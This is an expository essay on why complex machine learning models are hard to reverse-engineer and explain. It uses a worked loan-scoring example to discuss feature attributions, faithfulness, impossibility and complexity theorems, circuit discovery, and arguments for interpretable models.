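# The limits of reverse-engineering complex machine learning models

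## Models, settings and explanations

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. For example, it might turn a loan application into a probability of repayment. Programmers choose the function's general form rather than writing its rules by hand, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs fit past examples. Reverse-engineering a model means starting from the finished product and working out how it computes, why it gave a particular output, or why its developers configured it as they did.

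Some machine learning models are harder to reverse-engineer than others. Some can be written on one line, while others contain billions of numbers, and the engineers who built them cannot explain much of their behaviour even though they can see every number. Most research on the problem has gone into post-hoc explanations, in which a separate procedure or the model itself accounts for the model's behaviour after training. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly. In *Position*, a critique of the field, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but concede that nobody yet knows how to build an interpretable large language model.

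### A loan model small enough to read

Suppose a lender predicts repayment from three facts about an applicant, with money in thousands of dollars a month:

score = 0.8 × income − 1.5 × debt payments + 0.1 × years in current job − 2.0

An S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability. The lender approves anyone with a probability of 0.5 or above, which means a score of zero or above.

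The four numbers in the formula are the model's parameters, or weights. Training set them by starting with arbitrary values, measuring how badly the resulting probabilities matched a file of old loans, moving each number slightly in the direction that reduced the error, and repeating the last two steps many times. The lender's developers chose the rest. They used a weighted sum rather than, say, a neural network, and set the cutoff for approval at 0.5. They also fixed the learning rate, which scales each adjustment, at 0.1. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a value that controls training or the size of the model and is not learned as a weight. "Setting" is a broader term that covers every hyperparameter and design choice, including the type of model and the cutoff.

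An applicant earns $3,000 a month, pays $800 a month on existing debts and has held the same job for two years. The score is 2.4 − 1.2 + 0.2 − 2.0 = −0.6, the probability is about 35%, and the lender refuses the loan.

One way to explain the refusal is a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its share in the output. It needs a baseline, a reference input or population to compare with. If the baseline is the lender's average applicant, whose score is 0.95, the gap to explain is −1.55:

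| Input | Parameter | This applicant | Average applicant | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income ($1,000s) | 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −0.80 |
| Monthly debt payments ($1,000s) | −1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Years in current job | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | −0.30 |

Low income comes out as the main reason. SHAP, a popular attribution method, averages an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs. It gives the same three figures here because no input in this model changes the effect of another.

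But the lender could equally compare the applicant with people it narrowly approved last year. If they earned $3,200 on average, paid $300 on debts and had three years in the job, the shares are −0.16 for income, −0.75 for debt and −0.10 for the job, so debt is the main reason. A third answer would be a counterfactual explanation, which is a nearby input that would have received a different output. The applicant would have got the loan with an income of $3,750, or with debt payments of $400 and no change in income.

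All of these answers are correct, even though the model has only four parameters and all of them are known. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) treats it as normal for one decision to have several satisfactory explanations. It also separates two questions that applicants tend to confuse, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". The table answers only the first. The parameter of 0.1 doesn't show whether staying longer in one job makes people better at repaying loans, since job tenure may only be a stand-in for something else, such as age.

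### Where the complexity comes from

The loan model is easy to read because each parameter has its own meaning. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, give the similar example of a regression of cancer risk on age, where a scientist can see what the model has found by looking at the slope of the line. They say modern models are not this easy to read because they have many inputs and are nonlinear, meaning that nobody can write them as one weighted sum.

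Size is the most obvious part of the difficulty of reverse-engineering a model. Termine and colleagues discuss a 2011 classifier of cancer mutations that took 51 input values. Consider a modest neural network with 51 inputs and two intermediate layers of 100 units each, where a unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before it, transforms the sum and passes on the result. This network has 15,401 parameters, and none of them corresponds to a statement such as "debt counts against you".

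Interactions between inputs can also make even a very small model hard to explain. Suppose the lender adds a fifth parameter, 0.1, that multiplies the product of debt payments and years in the job. The effect of an extra $1,000 in debt payments is now −1.3 for someone two years into a job and −0.5 for someone ten years in, so no single number describes the effect of debt. With three inputs there are only three pairs to check, but with 51 there are 1,275 pairs, and more than two quadrillion possible groups if larger combinations matter.

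Some units respond to several unrelated concepts, and researchers call these units polysemantic. For example, one unit in a larger loan network might become active both for applicants who recently missed a payment and for seasonal workers without any debt. An analyst who sees only that the unit is active cannot tell which kind of applicant activated it, and a label based on the first few examples would be wrong for the rest. This is why an expert can have a full list of weights and still not understand the network. Zednik argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that opacity is more than ignorance of parameter values, and that knowing what a system's internal representations stand for often matters far more for explaining its behaviour than knowing individual connection weights.

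Complexity is also only one reason a model may be opaque to someone. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguished three kinds of opacity. A company or state may keep the model secret, the people it affects may lack the technical literacy to read it, or the computation may be too large for even an expert with full access to follow. Each kind needs a different remedy. If the lender hides its four parameters, publishing them ends the secrecy, but an applicant who has never seen an exponential function still needs a teacher or a plainer account. Neither remedy does much to make a network with a billion weights understandable.

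Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish prediction opacity from learning opacity. Prediction opacity is ignorance of what patterns the trained model encodes. Learning opacity is a lack of understanding of how the weights changed during training, and it affects even designers who can watch the whole process. They trace it to three properties of neural network training: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences later, each update feeds back into the next, and the path depends on the particular training data. Removing these properties would change how networks learn, so they conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their argument is conceptual and rests on an analogy with complex systems in the natural sciences, so it supports only a tentative conclusion.

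### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) insists on keeping the two apart and argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. Martens and colleagues give an example from credit scoring, in which an explanation cites employment stability even though the model does not use it. The applicant has no reason to doubt this explanation, because employment stability is something a lender would care about.

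Asking people whether an explanation seems right does not help either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could judge that would already understand the model. Better decisions by users also do not prove that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, since sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would not reflect the model's reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) raises a related worry about the reasoning that language models write out before answering. The text can be a valid derivation without being the computation that produced the answer, and it can omit factors that affected the result.

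Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. In an erasure test, they remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. The loan table passes this test, because replacing the applicant's income with the average raises the score to 0.2 and reverses the refusal, while replacing the debt payments or the job tenure alone does not. But the test assumes that inputs contribute independently, which is true of the four-parameter model but not once debt and tenure interact. Other tests make different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because test results can vary across tasks and models.

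Disproving that an explanation method is always faithful is also much easier than proving it, since one counterexample is enough to disprove it but a proof might require checking the entire input space. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail this strict standard, because explanations are approximations and lose information. They called for measuring degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and inputs. They hold "inherently interpretable" models to the same tests, because that label is only a claim until someone verifies it.

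In practice, few explainability papers formally define what an explanation should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that about 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness but only 11% contained such a definition. The figures are rough, since the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. In their separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

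An unfaithful explanation may be wrong at random, or it may be wrong in a consistent direction because of what the method assumes. Bias here means the consistent kind of error, not prejudice against social groups. For example, suppose a method gives a single weight for debt in the loan model with the fifth parameter: −1.0, the weight at the average tenure of five years. That figure understates the weight of debt for every applicant with a shorter tenure and overstates it for every applicant with a longer one, however much data the method has.

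### Four questions about a setting

One can ask four questions about the lender's learning rate of 0.1: what its value is, what it does to the model, why that value works, and why the developers chose it. People often confuse these questions, although the answers come from different sources.

The learning rate used to train a model is in the training script, if the script survives. Researchers can find out what it does by retraining the model with other values and comparing the results. Mathematics explains why it works, by showing that steps that are too large overshoot the point of lowest error and that tiny steps take too long to get there.

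The model's four parameters don't show why the developers chose a learning rate of 0.1. It may have been the default in their software, or a colleague may have used it on mortgages. They may also have run a hyperparameter search, which tries many values and keeps those that score best, and found that 0.1 beat 0.01 and 1. All of these histories end in the same script and the same parameters. Even the value can't be recovered from this model's parameters, since the error normally has a single lowest point and any learning rate that lets training settle there gives the same weights. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) note in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* that neural network training has several local minima, low points where it can come to rest, so a particular solution is usually hard to reproduce. Settings might well leave traces in such a network,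 but a trace of the learning rate would still not show why the developers chose it.

Developers may not have had much of a reason for choosing a model's settings. Roscher and colleagues call a choice "design transparent" when the designer can give reasons for it, and observe that developers often pick the number and size of a network's layers ad hoc or by rule of thumb. Termine and colleagues report a similar pattern in cancer genomics, where researchers usually justified cutoffs such as 0.5 on technical rather than biological grounds. They also give counterexamples. Engineers favour convolutional networks for images because these process different regions in parallel, and the designers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, built knowledge of how proteins fold into its structure. Neither group counts how often developers have a considered reason for a setting.

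When developers choose a setting by searching over possible values, the fact that it scored best partly explains their choice. But someone still decided which values to try and how to score them. A finished model can sometimes be used to disprove a claim about how a setting was chosen. If a lender says it set its cutoff to approve four applicants in ten, anyone with the model and the applications can check the approval rate. A match would prove little, because a cutoff of 0.5 chosen out of habit might give the same rate.

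The surest remedy is for developers to write down their reasons when they make their choices. *Learning by Design* (2021) proposes eight design questions for developers to answer, and calls the result a "pre hoc" explanation, comparable to registering a scientific experiment in advance. The questions cover the behaviour developers want from the model rather than technical details, so they would capture the reasons for an approval policy better than those for a learning rate.

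### Three claims and the evidence for them

These distinctions lead to three testable claims about the limits of reverse-engineering: complexity makes a model's inner workings hard to understand, post-hoc explanations have their own biases, and nobody can determine the reasons for a model's settings from the model alone.

Mathematical proofs bear on the first two claims. A proof covers every model of a stated kind, which no experiment can do, but it often concerns the worst case, and a lender's actual model may be an easier one. Experiments with known answers test explanations more directly. For example, researchers train a model to rely on income alone and check whether the method identifies income. They can then measure the error, but the models they work with are unlike the ones people use. Mechanistic interpretability tries to use a network's weights and activations to recover the algorithms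 it has learned. Each success challenges the first claim by showing that some complex behaviour is intelligible. The field mainly studies circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly carry out a given behaviour, and its main tools are sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features. Studies of users, auditors and courts show how explanations affect human decisions, but for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave, they cannot certify that an explanation is faithful.

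The claim about settings needs a different kind of evidence. Attempts to recover settings from finished models test identifiability, meaning whether the evidence is consistent with only one answer. They can recover every value without showing why anyone chose it. Case histories can show motives, because they draw on documents and the recollections of the people involved, but few exist, and people tend to remember their decisions as more orderly than they were. Surveys of what companies disclose measure how often an outsider could learn a value or a reason, but they can't show whether a company withheld its reason or never had one. To refute the claim outright, someone would have to take two models with the same weights, one whose learning rate came from a careful search and one that used a software default, and identify which was which from the weights alone.

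## Proofs that complex models resist short, complete explanations

A network's weights are a complete explanation of its behaviour, because anyone with a computer can use them to reproduce every output, but there are far too many to read. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a language model with seven billion parameters, which take up 56 billion bits when stored at eight bits each. Someone who reads English day and night at a typical 238 words a minute takes in about four billion bits a year, and would need 14 years to read that much.

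Suzuki and Wang prove that a much shorter explanation cannot always be just as complete. According to their theorem, no model and explanation can meet four conditions at once: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

### The four conditions in bits

Suzuki and Wang measure performance by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave to the output that occurred. The base-two logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity, is measured in bits. It is three bits for a model that gave the right answer a probability of 1/8, and zero for a model that was certain of the right answer.

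The complexity of the environment here means its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost always have high complexity because no program for printing them is much shorter than the list of results. The theorem uses the conditional version, the length of the shortest program that prints the output when given the input.

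A completely faithful explanation of a model is a text from which a fixed interpretation program can calculate, to any precision, the probability the model assigns to any output. A text that only identifies the model doesn't qualify, because then "model 17" would be a complete explanation of whichever model had that number.

Interpretability has no agreed mathematical definition, so Suzuki and Wang instead use a necessary condition for it, which is that the explanation is short. A short explanation can still be unintelligible, but nobody can take in one that is billions of characters long. Long, repetitive texts could be replaced by a short loop, so they are not an exception.

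Write Q(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to output y on input x, C(y | x) for the conditional complexity of y, and ℓ for the length of the explanation in bits. The theorem is then:

−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

The constant c does not depend on the model, the input or the output. Ignoring the small terms, log-perplexity plus the length of the explanation is at least the complexity of the output. The same bound holds for averages over everything the model encounters.

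The proof makes the explanation part of a program. To convey y to a recipient who already has x, a sender transmits the explanation followed by a short code. The recipient runs the interpretation program on the explanation to get the model's probabilities, then divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, giving each possible output a segment as long as its probability. The code is a binary fraction that falls inside the segment for y. Longer segments can be identified with fewer digits, so the code needs only about −log₂ Q(y | x) digits. The explanation, the code and some fixed decoding software together form a program that prints y from x, and by definition no such program can be shorter than C(y | x). The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) accounts for marking where the explanation ends, and c accounts for the software.

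For an illustration, take a model that receives a list of a million names and returns their seven-digit phone numbers, which the phone company assigned at random. Each number holds about 23.25 bits, so the complexity of the whole list is about 23.25 million bits. Without the small terms, the theorem gives these minimum lengths:

| Model | Log-perplexity (million bits) | Minimum length of a complete explanation (million bits) |
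|---|---|---|
| Treats every number as equally likely | 23.25 | 0 |
| Gives each right number a probability of 1/2 | 1 | 22.25 |
| Is certain of every right number | 0 | 23.25 |

At seven bits a character, the explanation of the middle model would be about 690,000 words long and take about 48 hours to read. Explaining the model that has learned nothing takes only a sentence. If the company had instead assigned consecutive numbers in alphabetical order, even a perfect model could be explained in a sentence, because one rule would generate the entire list.

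A model's explanation only has to include the complexity that the model has learned to predict. Suppose the company reassigned all the numbers at random every morning. The best possible model would still have a log-perplexity of 23.25 million bits, but its complete explanation would be that all numbers are equally likely. Suzuki and Wang therefore could not base their bound on entropy, the average unpredictability of the outputs. Average log-perplexity is never less than entropy, so a bound based on entropy would hold even for an explanation of length zero.

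### What the inequality leaves open

A program can always print an output by containing it, so an output's complexity can't exceed its length by more than a constant. The lender's output is a single bit, approve or refuse, so the inequality sets no useful minimum length for a complete explanation of one loan decision, however large the network that made it. It does set a useful minimum when outputs are long, or when one explanation has to cover many answers that follow no common rule. Suzuki and Wang point out that the inequality also applies to a model's inner workings if one counts the network's internal values as part of the output.

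An explanation can also be shorter if the reader has relevant background knowledge. A reader who already knows half the phone book needs only the other half explained. In the theorem, this knowledge is part of the interpretation program, whose length is included in the constant c. The bound is therefore informative only when the environment is much more complex than the reader's background knowledge.

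Nobody can calculate how complex the environment of a language model is. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this, and only hypothesize that no short program could produce good text. Their evidence is that text generation did not work well until large language models arrived. The hypothesis is plausible, because a language model has to know many arbitrary facts, such as birthdays and irregular spellings. But it does not determine the length of the shortest complete explanation, which could be anywhere between a modest lower bound and the full 56 billion bits.

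The biggest restriction on the result is that it covers only complete explanations. "The model stores a list of names and numbers and looks up each name" is a good explanation of the directory model. It omits more than 22 million bits but would still give an auditor most of the information they wanted. Suzuki and Wang recommend that researchers explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators assume explanations will always be incomplete. They leave the case of nearly faithful explanations to future work. An explanation that is allowed to be wrong on one input in a hundred might be far shorter than a perfect one, or only slightly shorter.

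### Short explanations that are hard to find

Even where a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. A researcher who wants to find the group of heads that carries out a task has 2^144 possible groups to consider, or about 2.2 × 10^43, because each head is either in the group or out of it. A computer that tested a billion groups every second would need about 7 × 10^26 years to test them all.

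A large number of candidates does not prove that a search is hard, because there may be a shortcut. If the lender's weighted sum had 51 yes-or-no inputs, the number of possible groups of inputs would be enormous, but the smallest change that reverses a refusal would still be easy to find. One would sort the inputs by how much each counts against the applicant, then flip them from the top until the score reaches zero. A proof that a problem is hard has to show that no such shortcut exists.

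In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues did this for several kinds of explanation. They compared perceptrons (weighted sums with a cutoff), multilayer perceptrons (neural networks with intermediate layers) and decision diagrams (a family that includes decision trees). All inputs and outputs were yes or no.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem in the class NP, one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP, the class of problems for which one can check a "no" answer in polynomial time. Problems that are complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ are believed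 to be harder still, because even checking a proposed solution seems to require a search. The class #P consists of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has.

| Question about one decision | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs reverse it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some k inputs guarantee it, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
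| Do these particular inputs guarantee it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases does the model accept? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The top row covers the search for a counterfactual explanation. Networks are the hardest to explain, or tied for hardest, in every row because their units can act as logical operations. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − a) outputs 1 when a is 0 and 0 when a is 1, so it acts as NOT. A unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) acts as AND. Combining these units can produce any logical formula, so a network can encode very difficult puzzles. A fast method for explaining every network would also solve these puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Nobody has proved this, so all of the hardness results depend on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

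Which models in the table are easier to explain depends on the question. Finding a smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision is NP-complete even for a decision tree, the textbook example of an interpretable model. Counting accepted cases exactly is as hard for a perceptron as for a network, but Barceló and colleagues show that good approximations are feasible only for the perceptron. They also found some evidence that depth makes networks harder to explain. If a further unproven assumption holds and the number of digits in each weight is limited, the top-row question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six.

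*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. An ensemble of just two linear models is intractable to explain, even though most kinds of explanation are easy to compute for either model alone. For an ensemble of only a few decision trees, many kinds of explanation take polynomial time. Three trees with 20 endpoints each, for instance, have at most 8,000 combinations of endpoints, and a computer can check them all. But an ensemble of many trees is intractable to explain even when each tree is tiny, so a lender who wants an explainable ensemble should cut the number of trees rather than their size.

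### The cost of finding circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about the neurons inside a multilayer perceptron rather than its inputs. Their basic problem is to find a sufficient circuit, a group of neurons that reproduces the network's output on its own. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so the interesting task is to find a small circuit.

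For a single input, deciding whether there is a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Approximation is also hard, since no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or find the smallest with high probability. Adolfi and colleagues obtained similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and for patching, in which researchers copy the neurons' activity from one input to another to see whether the output changes accordingly.

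Researchers normally test a proposed circuit on a sample of inputs, and a circuit that matches the network on that sample may fail on other inputs. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is computationally harder than finding one that works for a single input. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this difficulty partly explains the "interpretability illusions" other researchers have reported, in which an explanation looked faithful on test data but did not generalise. Their argument fits the reports, but a test set that is too narrow would produce the same illusion even if finding a circuit for all inputs were easy.

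Some weaker goals are achievable, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential to it. To find one, a researcher can remove neurons in any order until the output changes. The circuit just before the change is sufficient, and the neuron whose removal caused the change is essential. The other neurons in the circuit may be superfluous, and a different order might give a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues observe that a popular algorithm for automated circuit discovery works similarly, removing one component at a time if the effect is small. They suggest that this is why the algorithm often finds something useful but tends to include unnecessary parts.

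### Worst cases and ordinary ones

The hardness proofs show that no efficient method works on every network, but they rely on networks built to encode puzzles, and training might never produce such networks. Some models are also small enough to check exhaustively. If a lender uses 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are only 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a computer can answer every question in the table by running the model on all of them. Problems that are NP-complete in general also have solvers that work reasonably well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues propose using them to look for circuits that explain a single input.

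They are less hopeful that trained networks will turn out to be easy, because they think the available experiments count against real networks having a structure that makes ideal circuits easy to find. But those experiments show that current methods perform unevenly, and a better method might do well on the same networks. Barceló and colleagues are more cautious about their own results. They call for a finer analysis of which features make a model hard to explain in practice, and do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to human understanding. For example, a computer could find a smallest sufficient set of 400 inputs in a second, but the set would not help the applicant understand the decision.

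### Using a simpler model instead

All of these theorems take the complex model as given, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people often shouldn't. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she reasons that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. For decisions about bail or credit, she recommends that developers build a model people can understand from the start.

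Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret. Rudin presents a one-sentence model that predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. Neither predicts arrests very well, but the comparison shows that the secret formula gave the courts little extra accuracy on those data.

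Rudin's general argument rests on the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the best. Suppose the lender's best model misjudges 1,800 out of 10,000 old loans. With a margin of one percentage point, any model that misjudges up to 1,900 belongs to the set. There may be a great many of these, because repayment depends partly on illness, divorce and other events that no model can predict from the loan file. If the set is large and varied, it is likely to include a model simple enough to read.

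This is compatible with the impossibility theorem. When an outcome depends largely on chance, even the best model has a high log-perplexity, and an explanation has little predictable structure to convey. The theorem then allows a near-optimal model to have a short, complete explanation. Tabular data about people, with a few dozen meaningful columns and a noisy outcome, often fit this description.

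It is difficult to know in advance whether a simple model exists. Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), suggest a practical check. If several quite different learning methods reach similar accuracy on a data set, its Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is worth the effort. They hypothesize that many real data sets are like this, but do not prove it. The search can take a lot of computation, since finding the best small decision tree or rule list is NP-hard in general. But developers do this work once, before anyone uses the model, rather than for every person who asks for an explanation.

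A drawback of a large Rashomon set is that two models in it can have the same overall accuracy but disagree about a particular applicant, or refuse the same applicant for different reasons. Accuracy alone then can't explain why the lender uses one model rather than the other.

Rudin's case is much weaker for images and language. Unlike a column such as "prior offences", a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would explain nothing. Her research group has built image classifiers that justify a decision by pointing to similar parts of training pictures, such as the beak of a known bird, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. People can understand the comparison, but a deep network still calculates what counts as similar. There is still no interpretable large language model. Language resembles the random phone book more than the loan file, because much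 of what a good language model predicts is particular facts that no short rule could generate.

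## Proofs about feature attributions and counterfactuals

A lender that keeps a complex model can still explain individual decisions with a feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation. Suzuki and Wang's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only complete explanations. Computing such an explanation requires comparing the applicant with other inputs. The model does not determine which inputs to use, so each method makes its own assumption, and researchers have proved that these assumptions can make the explanations useless for questions people often use them to answer.

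### How the methods work

For example, a lender might use a model with one input, monthly income. The model's output is 0.2 for incomes up to $3,400, rises in a straight line to 0.8 at $3,600, and stays at 0.8 above that. The lender approves applicants whose output is at least 0.5, so it refuses one who earns $3,000.

A gradient explanation gives the slope of the output with respect to each input at the applicant's exact position. Here the slope for income is zero, because a few extra dollars change nothing. The gradient describes only the smallest possible neighbourhood, so it doesn't show that another $500 a month would get the applicant the loan.

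LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, uses a wider neighbourhood. It makes up inputs near the applicant, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, usually counting nearer inputs more heavily. The weights in this sum are the explanation. Suppose the made-up incomes are $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000, and all count equally. The outputs are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.3 per $1,000. If the made-up incomes are instead all within $100 of $3,000, the line is flat. Both lines are correct fits, so the explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user or the software chose.

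Integrated Gradients uses a baseline instead. For each input, it averages the slope along a straight path from the baseline b to the applicant x, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

score of input j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average slope for input j along the path

With a baseline of $4,000, the score is −0.6, because the applicant earns $1,000 less and the average slope is 0.6 per $1,000. With a baseline of $2,000, the score is zero, because the output is constant between $2,000 and the applicant's income of $3,000. For images, the usual baseline is an all-black picture, which is chosen by convention rather than derived from the model.

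SHAP normally takes a whole population as its baseline. With one input, the score is the applicant's output minus the population's average output. If half the population earns less than $3,400 and half earns more than $3,600, the average is 0.5 and the score is −0.3. With several inputs, SHAP also has to divide the difference among them. It starts with none of the applicant's values, reveals them one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. Write d for the number of inputs and v(S) for the expected output of someone whose values are known only for the inputs in the set S. The score is then:

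Φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out input j, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. The formula does not specify how to calculate v(S) when inputs are correlated.

In theory, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision, so here it is raising income to $3,500. With more than one input, finding the smallest change requires a measure of distance, such as how many dollars of income count as much as a year in a job. In practice, most software only searches locally, for instance by following the slope of the model's output, and stops at some nearby input with a different decision, even though a closer one may exist.

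Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and a common version of SHAP, amount to fitting a simple function to the model locally. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they fit over and how they measure the error.

### Inputs that carry the same information

Suppose the model is f = x₁. A second input, x₂, is an exact copy of x₁, both average 0 across the population, and the applicant's values are (1, 1). Interventional SHAP ignores the correlation and fills in unknown inputs with values from the whole population. Observational SHAP respects it, and fills them in with values from people who match the applicant on the known inputs. The expected outputs are:

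| Known values | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If x₁ comes first, the expected output goes from 0 to 1 in both versions, and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, the expected output in interventional SHAP stays at 0, because fixing x₂ doesn't change the distribution used for x₁, and x₁ then adds 1. The final interventional scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In observational SHAP, x₂ being 1 implies that x₁ is also 1, so whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5.

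The scores of 1 and 0 correctly describe the formula, which never uses x₂, and the scores of 0.5 and 0.5 correctly describe the information in the inputs, since either input is enough to predict the output. The difference matters to an auditor if, for example, x₂ is nationality and x₁ is a document code that always matches it. Interventional SHAP then gives nationality a score of zero even though the model treats nationalities differently. Observational SHAP reveals this, but it would also give half the credit to a harmless input that the model doesn't use.

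Another weakness of interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on combinations such as (1, 0), which never occur when the inputs are copies. The model g = 10x₁ − 9x₂ gives every real applicant the same output as f, but its interventional scores for this applicant are 10 and −9. A developer could choose almost any pair of scores that add up to 1 without changing any real decisions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a more general version of this for data confined to the line where two inputs are equal. They add that the most widely used SHAP software relies on the interventional version because it is much easier to estimate.

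Correlation also makes rankings of inputs depend on chance differences in training. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ are equally accurate here, so both belong to the Rashomon set. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it changes if retraining switches between them. A ranking that never changes must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the inputs tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (without ties) when inputs are correlated. In this example, averaging the inputs' scores over many retrained models gives each input 0.5, which is stable but doesn't describe either model.

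Explanation methods can assign importance to inputs that are unrelated to what the model predicts. Suppose a lender records each applicant's total pay this month and how much of it was a one-off bonus. Only regular pay predicts repayment, so a good model subtracts the bonus from the total. The bonus is then a suppressor variable, an input that has no statistical association with repayment but helps the model clean up another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, both versions of SHAP and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to suppressors. The model does subtract the bonus, so these scores describe it accurately, but they don't show that people with bonuses are less likely to repay.

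### Why a score can be no better than a guess

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are popular partly because they satisfy two axioms, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Both sound like minimum standards for a sensible method, and plain gradients don't satisfy completeness.

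Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a score with these properties may not show how a small change in a feature would affect the output. Suppose a model's only input is income, and it outputs 0.4 at both the baseline and the applicant's income. Completeness forces the score to be 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The score is 0 whether the output is the same at every income, rises steeply at the applicant's income, so that a small raise would win the loan, or falls steeply there, so that a small raise would hurt the applicant's chances.

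The argument extends to many inputs and to any score. For any behaviour near the applicant, such as "the output rises with income", and any score for income, one can build a model that has both. The model depends only on income and behaves as chosen near the applicant. Linearity means the other inputs don't affect the score, and completeness means the score is the applicant's output minus the baseline average. Raising or lowering the output at incomes far from the applicant's can shift that average until income gets the chosen score.

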